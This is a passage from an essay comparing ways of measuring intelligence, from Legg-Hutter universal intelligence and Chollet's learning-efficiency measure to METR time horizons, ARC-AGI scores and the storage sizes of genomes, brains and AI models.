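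Nobody can check, because K isn't computable and so neither is Υ. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it from a large sample of randomly generated environments. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test already does something similar for plain sequences, with Levin's measure in place of K. As in the formula, the complexity is that of the question, not of whoever answers it. In one of the easier questions, with a complexity of 9, the test-taker has to continue the sequence a, d, g, j. The answer is m. A harder one, rated 12, is a, a, z, c, y, e, x. Two sequences alternate here, one running backwards through the alphabet and the other forwards in steps of two, so the answer is g. People have taken the test, with results that Legg and Hutter call intuitively reasonable.

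The measure is still used as a definition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes progress in AI as a rise in an agent's hypothetical Legg-Hutter score over all computable tasks or some other very broad set of tasks.

### A different reference machine can change the order

Under the invariance theorem, changing the reference machine shifts K by at most a constant number of bits. But the formula uses K in an exponent, so a 10-bit shift can change a weight about a thousandfold.

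The toy case needs only a small change. On a new machine, the one-digit program "0" runs the specialist's environment, and a program that starts with "1" runs whatever the rest of it would have run on the old machine. The complexity of the specialist's environment drops from 12 bits to 1, and the complexity of every other environment rises by 1 bit. The specialist now scores 0.5 and the generalist about 0.14, although neither agent has changed.

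Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that such reversals can be almost as large as the scale allows. Hutter helped devise the measure, and the two call their results "entirely negative". One proof uses an environment that never gives any reward if the agent starts with AIXI's first action, and always gives the maximum reward if it starts with any other. Some reference machine gives this environment 99% of the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

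Another proof shows how any computable policy, even "do nothing", can come close to the highest possible score. It constructs a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. If this world has enough of the weight, hardly any agent can do better than follow the policy. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective unless somebody can identify a natural reference machine.

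Legg and Hutter had seen a milder form of the problem in 2007. They proposed allowing only simple reference machines, and expected that switching between them would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. They also reported that the order of their simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of reference machine. This is a fair reply to the toy case, because nobody would choose a machine with a special command for one arbitrary environment unless they wanted the specialist to win.

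Turning "natural" into a rule is harder. One candidate rule requires that the chosen machine and a standard one each be able to simulate the other with a short interpreter. Leike and Hutter object that somebody still has to choose the standard. Their constructions also suggest that the rule would admit some bad machines. Shrinking all the old weights by a factor of about a hundred takes about seven bits in one direction, and the interpreter in the other direction mainly needs a description of the favoured policy, which is very short for "do nothing". The physicist Markus Müller tried to select a machine by rating each one according to how briefly the others could imitate it, but the ratings never reach a stable state, so the method doesn't single one out.

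The objection weakens the claim that universal intelligence is free of human choices more than it weakens the idea of judging agents by performance. Someone comparing programs with people can choose tasks that matter to people and say so.

### Levels of AGI and its successor

Researchers at Google DeepMind state the performance view most plainly in *Levels of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues. Its first principle is to judge a system by what it can do, not by the process behind it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) summarises the scheme as rating performance and generality separately, with autonomy as a third dimension. The performance levels are emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman, and each can apply to a narrow or a general system. AlphaZero can therefore be superhuman at board games without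 being any kind of general intelligence, which partly supports both sides of the argument over chess.

The levels in *Levels of AGI* correspond to percentiles of human performance, but the paper contains no ready-made tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* criticises it for listing only requirements for future tests, leaving the link between percentiles and levels partly unspecified, and having no fixed procedure for revising either.

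Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Morris and Legg, try to fill some of these gaps in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). They list ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. An AI system would take several tests of each faculty, with questions its developers had not seen. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would take the same tests under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show the percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty.

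Burnell and colleagues also quote what they identify as the first use of the term AGI, by Mark Gubrud in 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory. Gubrud required a system to rival the human brain "in complexity and speed" as well as in its use of general knowledge. Burnell and colleagues leave complexity out of their list of ten faculties. The list focuses on what a system can accomplish, "not on how it does so", and they treat speed as a useful extra measurement. A system with a very short program that reached the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would not be marked down for the program's length. Deep Blue would presumably come last or nearly last in most of them.

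It can be difficult to decide what counts as part of the system being tested. An AI model may come with a search engine, a calculator and other programs, and Burnell and colleagues would test them all together because they are often hard to separate. They admit that this is rather like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a computer. The profile is also designed to describe human faculties, so it could miss an ability that no human has.

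Many of the tests did not exist yet when the framework appeared. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to help fill them.

### Time horizons and the capabilities index

Two narrower measures already produce regular figures. One, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses performance in human working time. According to a blogger's review of the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, people first attempt software tasks for up to eight hours, with extra pay for speed or success. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful people's times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. AI models then attempt the same tasks.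 A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, however long the model takes.

The original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. By May, METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

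The January revision also shows how much such a figure depends on the choice of tasks. With a partly new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2024 had been 109 days under the old set. The models were the same, and METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in their spread of difficulty. Leike and Hutter's theorem describes an extreme case of this dependence. The revision changed the gaps between models considerably, but GPT-5 was ahead of GPT-4 on both sets.

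To avoid relying on one set of tasks, the research institute Epoch AI combines many. Its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a single scale built from nearly 40 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. A statistical procedure estimates the models' capability and the benchmarks' difficulty together. A model rates as capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark rates as difficult if capable models do badly on it. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared if other models' results link their tests.

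Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on this scale grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave OpenAI's flagship model of that name a score of 167.

A score of 167 is hard to interpret without knowing how Epoch AI set the scale. Epoch AI assigned 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so GPT-5's 15% higher score doesn't mean it is 15% more capable. Epoch AI calls a single score an abstract number and publishes curves that convert it into the expected result on each benchmark. The scale also has no human level, and placing Kasparov on it would require him to take enough of the tests.

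## The case for learning efficiency as the measure

A test score doesn't show how a system acquired its skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Chollet (2019) argues that this undermines comparisons between people and machines, because developers can raise a program's skill by writing the solution into it or by giving it unlimited practice.

Deep Blue is his example of the first. For the second, he describes a table that stores every situation it has met with a good response, and answers a new situation by looking up the most similar old one. With enough practice data, such a table could master any video game, but it would never get better at handling anything really new. A less extreme case is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found strategies that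 reliably beat it.

Chollet thinks people overlook this because among humans, skill at chess is a sign of wider ability. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a strong player must have been able to learn it. Deep Blue's engineers did the learning, and Chollet considers the finished program no more intelligent than the ink and paper that record a proof.

He therefore separates the "intelligent system", which acquires skills, from the "skill program" that it produces. AlphaZero's trained network is a skill program, and its training procedure is the system to assess. Comparing a brain with Deep Blue's code means comparing a learner with something that other learners made, so neither the match result nor the difference in complexity shows which of two learners is better.

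### Priors, experience and generalization difficulty

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

To make this exact, he uses conditional algorithmic complexity rather than the complexity of the whole system. The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y as input. If S is the shortest program that performs a task to a required standard, then three quantities describe the learner's position, each as a fraction of K(S).

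Priors are what the system already has of the solution before training:

P = [K(S) − K(S | system at the start)] / K(S).

Experience, E, is the relevant new information that the system receives in training. For each step, take the number of bits of S the system still lacks and subtract the number it would lack if it made perfect use of the latest data. E is the sum of these differences, divided by K(S). Suppose a fast learner learns everything it needs in ten steps and a slow one takes a hundred. If both go through all hundred, the last ninety add nothing to the fast learner's E, because they contain nothing new for it. All hundred count for the slow learner, whose E can exceed 1 because the same information counts each time the learner receives it, until it has learned it.

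Generalization difficulty, G, is how far the task goes beyond its training examples. Let T be the shortest program that does as well as possible on those examples. Then

G = K(S | T, system at the start) / K(S),

which is the share of the solution that neither T nor the system's starting knowledge supplies. (Chollet's text calls it the share that they explain, but his formula gives the share that they leave unexplained.)

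Chollet illustrates the idea with points on a line. In training, −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if the number is above zero". This rule fails on the test point, −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future requires a longer program.

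Chollet differs here from Legg and Hutter, whose measure favors agents that prefer the simplest explanation. Under Chollet's formula, a task has no generalization difficulty if the simplest rule that fits the examples also works in the test. Continuing 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 would therefore earn no credit, which seems too harsh, since finding the simplest rule can itself be hard.

### The ratio

For a single task and a single course of training, the three quantities combine into

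skill × G / (P + E).

In words, a system rates highly if it reaches a high level of skill on tasks that go well beyond their training examples, and if it needs little relevant information to do so, whether built in or received. The full formula is

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × G / (P + E) ],

where θ is the required level of skill, ω is the value that people place on reaching it, and p(C) is the probability of a particular course of training C. The sum covers only the courses after which the system reaches the required level, so a learner that often fails gets a lower rating.

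Here are four invented systems, all of which reach the same level of skill on a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long.

| System | Priors P | Experience E | Difficulty G | G / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Fast learner with a million irrelevant bits added | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Program with the solution built in | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

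The third row bears on premise 4, the claim that far higher complexity means far higher intelligence. The extra million bits make the system enormously more complex, but its rating barely changes, because Chollet counts only information relevant to the task. Relevant built-in bits lower the rating, as the last row shows. A defender of the brain who adopts this measure can't cite the brain's complexity as a merit, because some of it may be irrelevant to the task, and the part that is inherited knowledge about the task lowers the brain's rating.

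Legg and Hutter looked for an absolute scale, but Chollet uses human tasks as the standard because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, for instance, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. He acknowledges that the values ω depend on what people care about, and says his definition is meant to guide research and isn't the "one true" one. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue on his proposal, one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but agrees that such efficiency is a sign of it.

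### AlphaZero's 44 million games

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero trained for chess by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after about four hours, when it had completed three-sevenths of its training steps. If it played at a steady rate, it had played about 19 million games by then.

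The blog Decision Science News compared AlphaZero's training with a deliberate overestimate of how much a young human grandmaster has played, 100 games a day for ten years, or 365,000 games. AlphaZero needed about 50 times as many games to surpass Stockfish, and its full training took 120 times as many. Someone who played ten-minute games day and night for a hundred years would finish only about 5.3 million, less than an eighth of AlphaZero's total.

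The comparison isn't quite fair to AlphaZero. Chollet says that two systems should be compared by the experience they need to reach the same skill, but the 19 million games took AlphaZero past Stockfish, which plays far better than any grandmaster. AlphaZero must have passed grandmaster level after fewer games. People also learn from coaches, books and other players' games, which a count of their own games leaves out. But even a tenth of AlphaZero's 19 million games would be five times the inflated human figure.

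Built-in knowledge doesn't make up the difference. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero the rules, a network whose structure matched the grid of the board, the typical number of legal moves and a maximum game length. They used the same algorithm for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but trained a separate copy for each game from random weights, so nothing learned from chess reduced the practice needed for the other two. Shogi took another 24 million games and Go another 21 million. To test whether learning carries over, Chollet suggests that developers train a system on one game and an examiner then measure how much practice it needs to master variants the developers have never seen.

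The formula itself does not work as intended for chess, because K measures program length and the shortest program that solves chess is an exhaustive search. AlphaZero already has the rules, which are most of what that program needs, so its priors are close to 1, while its experience and the generalization difficulty are close to 0. This gives AlphaZero a very low rating, but the 44 million games it played contribute almost nothing to that result, and a person who knows the rules would be rated just as low. To make practice count in the way Chollet intends, the formula would need a limit on computation. He mentions computing time as an optional addition, but it looks essential for games with simple rules.

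### Evolution's share

Counting a human's games from birth and AlphaZero's from random weights can look unfair to the machine, because hundreds of millions of years of evolution had already produced brains that learn well. If all the lives and deaths in that process counted as human experience, AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess would seem few.

Chollet treats what people inherit as priors, and he counts only the information that reaches them, not the effort that went into finding it. He describes evolution as an "extremely low-bandwidth" channel. It can pass on only information that affected survival, and only about features of the world that stayed the same for a very long time, which excludes anything as recent as chess. The limited size of the genome also restricts how much people can inherit. He therefore expects innate human knowledge to consist of a few basics, most of which other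 primates share. Following Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology, he lists objects and how they move, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and the geometry of space.

This is a good answer to the suspicion that people inherit the skills they seem to learn, but a less complete one for the ability to learn, which people also inherit. Chollet doesn't count innate learning strategies as priors, because he considers them the intelligence that the test is supposed to measure. His measure rates how good a learner is, regardless of what it took to produce it. That is consistent as long as the same rule applies to machines, so that DeepMind's years of failed designs don't count against AlphaZero either.

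Language models are harder to place because developers first train them on vast amounts of text, which could be compared to evolution or to schooling. The choice matters less for Chollet's ratio than it might seem, because relevant information from the text goes into the denominator either way. It counts as priors if the trained model is the starting point and as experience if the untrained model is.

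### Compression and energy

In the late 1990s, the computer scientist David Dowe and the philosopher Alan Hájek proposed adding a compressed representation to the Turing test. Their proposal also concerns learning, because they reasoned that learning from examples means finding regularities in them, and that regularities make a shorter description possible.

Multiplication is a simple example. A table of all products of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries, while a general procedure for multiplying takes a few lines. Both give the same answers, but only the procedure would satisfy Dowe and Hájek. Their demand conflicts with premise 4 less than it seems, because the two concern different lengths. The table and the procedure have about the same algorithmic complexity, because the shortest program for one is also the shortest for the other. They differ in the length of the description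 that each machine stores. A single system could satisfy both demands if it stored a great deal of knowledge compactly.

Chollet uses the example of the points on a line to warn against taking compression too far, because the shortest summary of past data can leave out information a system will need later.

Other measures divide performance by the computation or energy used. DeepMind (2018) estimated that a human grandmaster considers hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands, and the best conventional chess programs tens of millions. By this measure, AlphaZero is much closer to the human than programs like Deep Blue are.

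Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, proposes a general ratio,

Φ = power in watts / I,

where I is a weighted total of the system's scores on a fixed list of tasks. A lower Φ is better. His lower limit for it comes from physics. Erasing one bit of information releases at least k·T·ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature, which is about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. Perrier assumes that a system's intelligence is at most α times the number of irreversible operations it performs, such as erasing a memory. If real hardware uses F times the minimum energy, then over a period τ

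Φ ≥ (k·T·ln 2 × F) / (α × τ).

Engineers can therefore improve a system by making the hardware less wasteful or by getting more intelligence out of each operation. Perrier writes that brains use orders of magnitude less power than the most capable AI models for comparable intelligence, but his theorems are about limits and don't measure brains or AI models. He also says it is unclear how far his assumption about irreversible operations holds.

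The ratio is a weak measure of intelligence because it can rank a system above a far more capable one. Suppose a 20-watt brain scores 1 and a toy that draws a tenth of a watt scores 0.01. The brain's Φ is 20 and the toy's is 10, so the toy ranks higher, since a lower Φ is better. Chollet's rule that systems must reach the same level of skill before their efficiency is compared would prevent this. Running the same program on a more efficient chip also improves its Φ. That matters to an engineer paying for electricity, but it is hard to see how it makes the program more intelligent.

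### The ARC-AGI tests

Since nobody can compute his formula, Chollet designed a test that holds priors and experience roughly constant. The test, ARC (now called ARC-AGI-1), consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids, before and after a change. The test-taker has to work out the rule and gets three attempts to draw the second grid for a new case. In one puzzle the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and in another a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle. The puzzles contain no words and are meant to require nothing beyond Core Knowledge. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers couldn't solve them and build in the answers.

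Three people with high IQs worked on the puzzles separately, and at least one of them solved each puzzle. In 2019 Chollet knew of no machine learning method that could make real progress on them. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was scoring 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on its successor, ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

A pass or fail on a puzzle doesn't show how much experience the test-taker needed. Chollet named this as a weakness in 2019 and suggested letting test-takers interact with a task and counting how much feedback they required. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, does something similar with 135 turn-based games. They come without instructions, so players have to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the score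 for each level as

(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI gets 1%. Only actions that change the state of the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. The human figure in this formula is that of the second-best of ten first-time players.

The best scores rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months.

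| Model | Setup | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March 2026) | Official | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (by July 2026) | Official | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Official | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses used for Astra. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. EconoTimes (2026) later reported the same two scores.

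OpenAI had already argued for such features in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after GPT-5.6 Sol's low official result. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that general-purpose settings open to every customer are fair but software made for the benchmark is not.

### Does an ARC-AGI-3 score still measure efficiency?

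Action efficiency measures how much experience a player needs within a game. With the Provider Adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median human who completed the level, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating humans from AI. AlphaZero needed far more practice than any human, but Astra usually needs less than the median human in these games, so a defender of the brain can no longer assume that people always learn from fewer examples.

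The gap between Astra's two scores seems to come mostly from memory. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points higher than its score at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. A person who forgot their train of thought after every move and had only notes to go by would probably need more moves too. The higher score may therefore be better for comparing Astra with people, who keep their memories during the test. The lower score is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all face the same conditions in the Standard harness.

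Priors are a bigger problem. In 2019 Chollet wrote that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it, and a model trained on a large part of the world's text has far more than Core Knowledge. Such a model may need few actions because it learns quickly or because it has seen many similar games, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. Preparation can have a large effect. In an early trial by ARC Prize and Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on one they didn't.

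Opus 5 raises the same question, since Anthropic developed it after ARC-AGI-3's format became public. The Decoder reports that this may have allowed Anthropic to train it on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that the training included the actual ones. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined its rules in a less familiar way. Ning says these results are consistent with training on similar games, which in Chollet's terms would mean that some of the improvement came from priors.

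The score also leaves out the cost of thinking. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots results against cost per task and treats the relation between the two as a key measure of efficiency. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $139 per game even if it covered all 135 games in the benchmark. The human testers received roughly $12.78 per game before bonuses, and ARC Prize estimates that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. These figures are only roughly comparable, because a commercial price doesn't measure energy use. But they suggest that people still cost far less than Astra in games where it now needs fewer moves than they do.

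## How large the gap is: genome, brain, source code and trained network

Chollet's distinction between a learner and the skills it has acquired also matters for premise 3, the claim that the brain is far more complex than the program that beat it. A brain has at least two sizes. The genome that starts it off fits on a memory stick, while a full list of an adult's synapses, the connections between neurons, would fill at least several large hard drives. Programs vary as widely in size. The code that trains a Go network can be over a thousand times smaller than the finished network. The list of synapses is more than a hundred billion times the size of a tiny chess program's source code, but the genome is smaller than the weights of a large language model.

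Comparisons are fairest between things at the same stage of learning. A genome is best compared with the code of a learning program, because both exist before any learning has happened, and an adult brain with trained weights, because both contain the results of learning. A hand-written chess engine does not fit neatly into either pair, since its programmers did the learning and wrote the results into the code.

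All the sizes below are description lengths, and so only upper bounds on algorithmic complexity.

### A brain in 25 megabytes

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and takes two bits to store, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes (MB). The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil thinks the brain's design takes up only a small part of that. According to a press report that Myers quotes in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Kurzweil starts from about 800 million bytes, compresses them to 50 million by removing repetition, and assigns half of the result to the brain. He equates those 25 million bytes with a million lines of code. According to the same report, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate a brain.

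Kurzweil's compression step is doubtful. He calls it lossless, meaning the original can be recovered exactly, but programs designed to compress DNA shorten a human genome by only about a fifth, because many of its repeated passages have picked up different mutations and no longer match. His 50 million bytes make more sense as a guess at how much of the genome does anything. The blog post *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* estimates this more directly, from the 10 to 15% of human DNA thought to encode something relevant, and gets 75 to 115 MB for the whole body. Nobody knows how much of that specifies the brain.

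In *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, published by Edge, Kurzweil put the useful information in the whole genome at 23 million bytes, which he noted was less than Microsoft Word. People still make the comparison with larger numbers, for instance 1.55 gigabytes (GB) for a human and 2.1 GB for Word. The human figure counts the nearly identical copies of the genome from both parents. Word's size is also a poor guide to its complexity, because storage is cheap and its developers have little reason to keep it short. Early versions came on a small stack of floppy disks. Both figures are loose upper bounds, so they can't show which of the two could be produced by a shorter program.

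The comparison also leaves out what people add later. A person's genome doesn't contain the language they will speak, just as a copy of Word doesn't contain the documents its users will write.

### Myers's objection

The biologist PZ Myers calls Kurzweil's starting point, that the genome contains the brain's design, "utterly false". He argues that the genome contains a set of molecular tools with some conditional logic, and that the brain emerges as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," he writes, and he considers the program to be the organism's development.

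One of his examples is RHEB, a protein with only 184 amino acids. Myers says that Kurzweil's method would shrink it to about 12 bytes. Yet nobody can understand what RHEB does without knowing how it interacts with other proteins in a complicated regulatory pathway, and biologists had to work that out by experiment. They couldn't have calculated it from the sequence. (The 12 bytes are a little unfair. A gene for 184 amino acids takes 138 bytes at two bits per letter, and the repetition that Kurzweil wants to remove lies mostly outside the genes.)

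Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to derive the brain from its genome. He had used the genome's size only to answer people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He also pointed to repetition in the brain. The cerebellum, which helps with skills such as catching a ball, repeats a module of four types of neurons about ten billion times.

Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, objected that the size of a seed sets no upper limit on the complexity of the process it starts if later interactions add information. Nobody would count the transistors in an Intel processor and conclude that operating systems and computer games need very little information. He accepted that the cortex repeats similar elements, but said each of its pyramidal neurons is "as unique as a snowflake", in ways that matter and that the genome doesn't specify.

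Kurzweil and Myers mean different things by complexity. Predicting what a protein does is hard because it takes a lot of computation and because biologists don't yet know enough, but algorithmic complexity measures neither. Interactions that follow fixed rules add no bits beyond those in the seed and the rules, however intricate the outcome. Kurzweil's count does omit the rules, which here include chemistry and the workings of the egg cell. But for Myers's objection to hold, the extra information has to come from somewhere other than the interactions themselves.

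In his own analogy, a processor doesn't contain the games that people later run on it, because programmers supply them from outside. This suggests that learning similarly brings outside information into a brain, while protein folding adds none. Suppose an animal needs a protein with a certain function, and only one random sequence in 2^100 has it. The genome then needs roughly 100 bits to specify a sequence that works, however hard the folding is to simulate, because folding turns those bits into a shape without adding to the design. A child who learns the names of animals, however, takes in information that was never in the egg. An adult brain can therefore contain far more useful information than the DNA that built it.

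Even learning adds complexity only if it draws on outside information. AlphaZero had only the rules and its own games, so training added almost nothing to its complexity. Chance is the other source of extra bits. Random events during growth may account for many of the differences between Myers's snowflakes. Whether such bits should count is a separate problem.

### What an adult brain adds

Kurzweil agrees that an adult brain takes far more information to describe than its genome contains. In the essay on Edge, he estimated that the brain has 100 trillion connections and that describing them would take a million times as much information as the genome holds. That is 23 terabytes (TB, a million megabytes each) if he meant his 23 million useful bytes, or 800 TB if he meant the uncompressed genome. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes a bolder claim, that the brain is "at least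 100 million times simpler than it appears". Multiplying his 50 million bytes by 100 million gives an apparent size of 5,000 TB.

These totals differ so much partly because people disagree on what to record about a synapse. One candidate is its strength. In *Nanoconnectomic Upper Bound on the Variability of Synaptic Plasticity* (2015), Thomas Bartol and colleagues reconstructed a small piece of a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. They looked for pairs of synapses that joined the same two cells and so should have had the same history of signals. The synapses in each pair were so similar in size that the team concluded there could be about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits per synapse. If all 100 trillion human synapses stored that much, their strengths would come to 59 TB.

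A list of synapse strengths is useless without the wiring, which takes more space to record. The cortex has about 10 billion neurons with about 10,000 synapses each. Identifying one of 10 billion neurons takes 33 bits, so listing every synapse's target takes about 410 TB. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) gives two lower figures for the same wiring, at least 10^15 bits (125 TB) and about 260 TB. Estimates of the storage needed to emulate a whole brain are much higher, from about 8,000 TB to a million TB, depending on how much detail the emulation must include.

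*Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* gives a very different estimate, that adult intelligence fits into less than 300 MB. This total combines the information in the egg with the information acquired later. The relevant genome supplies up to 115 MB, and the speech that a child in a talkative American family hears before the age of ten supplies about 150 MB as compressed text. The books for a college degree add only about 5.5 MB. The estimate excludes randomness, redundancy and character traits that don't affect basic mental functioning.

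Adding up the inputs gives a sound upper bound if the list is complete. The weak point is the assumption that adults' talk contains most of what an infant learns by looking, touching and dropping things. The post supports this by noting that blind people become intelligent too, but they still have touch and hearing. A count of raw sensory input would be far larger. If the eyes send the brain roughly 10 million bits a second, twenty years of sixteen-hour days bring in more than 500 TB, though most of that is repetitive and is not retained. The 300 MB figure is better read as a guess at how much a person needs to know, while the estimate of hundreds of terabytes for the brain describes how much a detailed map of it would contain.

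### From 487 bytes to a terabyte

Chess programs can be very short. BootChess, released in 2015, takes up 487 bytes, beating a record of 672 bytes from the early 1980s. It plays badly and leaves out some of the rules, such as castling. Stockfish, which AlphaZero overtook in training, is much longer. Its source code has over 10,000 lines, or roughly half a megabyte, and the neural network it now uses to score positions adds tens of megabytes or more.

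A learning program needn't be long either. The plainest version of Andrej Karpathy's llm.c trains the language model GPT-2 with about 1,000 lines of C and no machine-learning library. An AlphaZero-style program needs different parts, including the rules of Go and a search algorithm, but a compact version should be similar in size, perhaps 50 kilobytes (KB).

The trained network is much larger. AlphaZero's network has 38 main layers with 256 × 256 × 9 weights each, or 22.4 million in all, and the smaller layers bring the total to about 23 million. At the usual 32 bits per weight, the weights take up 92 MB.

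Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, which take up about a terabyte at 8 bits each. Some of that space may not contain information. John Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns, so a model can reproduce them only by memorizing them. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and found that they stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Both experiments used models far smaller than Kimi K2, so applying their results to it is an extrapolation.

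| Stage | Object | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | Human genome | 3.1 billion base pairs × 2 bits | 775 MB |
| Before learning | Relevant part of the genome, whole body | 10–15% of 775 MB | about 75–115 MB |
| Before learning | Kurzweil's estimate for the brain | Half of 50 MB | 25 MB |
| Before learning | AlphaZero-style learner | 1,000 lines × 50 characters (rough) | 50 KB |
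| After learning | Adult brain, strengths of synapses | 10^14 synapses × 4.7 bits | 59 TB |
| After learning | Adult cortex, wiring | 10^14 synapses × 33 bits | 410 TB |
| After learning | AlphaZero's Go network | 23 million weights × 32 bits | 92 MB |
| After learning | Trillion-parameter model, as stored | 10^12 weights × 8 bits | 1 TB |
| After learning | The same model, estimated information | 10^12 weights × 2 to 3.6 bits | 250–450 GB |
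| Written by hand | BootChess | Size of the program | 487 bytes |
| Written by hand | Stockfish, source code only | 12,000 lines × 40 characters (rough) | 0.5 MB |

### Which gaps are large

Before learning, the human side is larger. Kurzweil's 25 MB figure for the brain is 500 times the size of the learner's code, and the full genome is about 15,000 times its size. The gap depends on what counts as part of the program. Most researchers write their learners with a library such as PyTorch, which takes up over 200 MB, and including it would make the program larger than Kurzweil's figure for the brain. A genome similarly needs an egg cell, and the things that the code and the genome rely on are hard to measure in bits.

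Premise 3 looks secure for board games, because after learning the brain takes far more space to describe than the Go network. The strengths of its synapses alone take up about 640,000 times as much space as AlphaZero's weights, and its wiring takes up more than four million times as much. The gap is even wider in strict algorithmic complexity, because the 50 KB learner and a starting value for its random numbers could in principle regenerate the 92 MB of weights.

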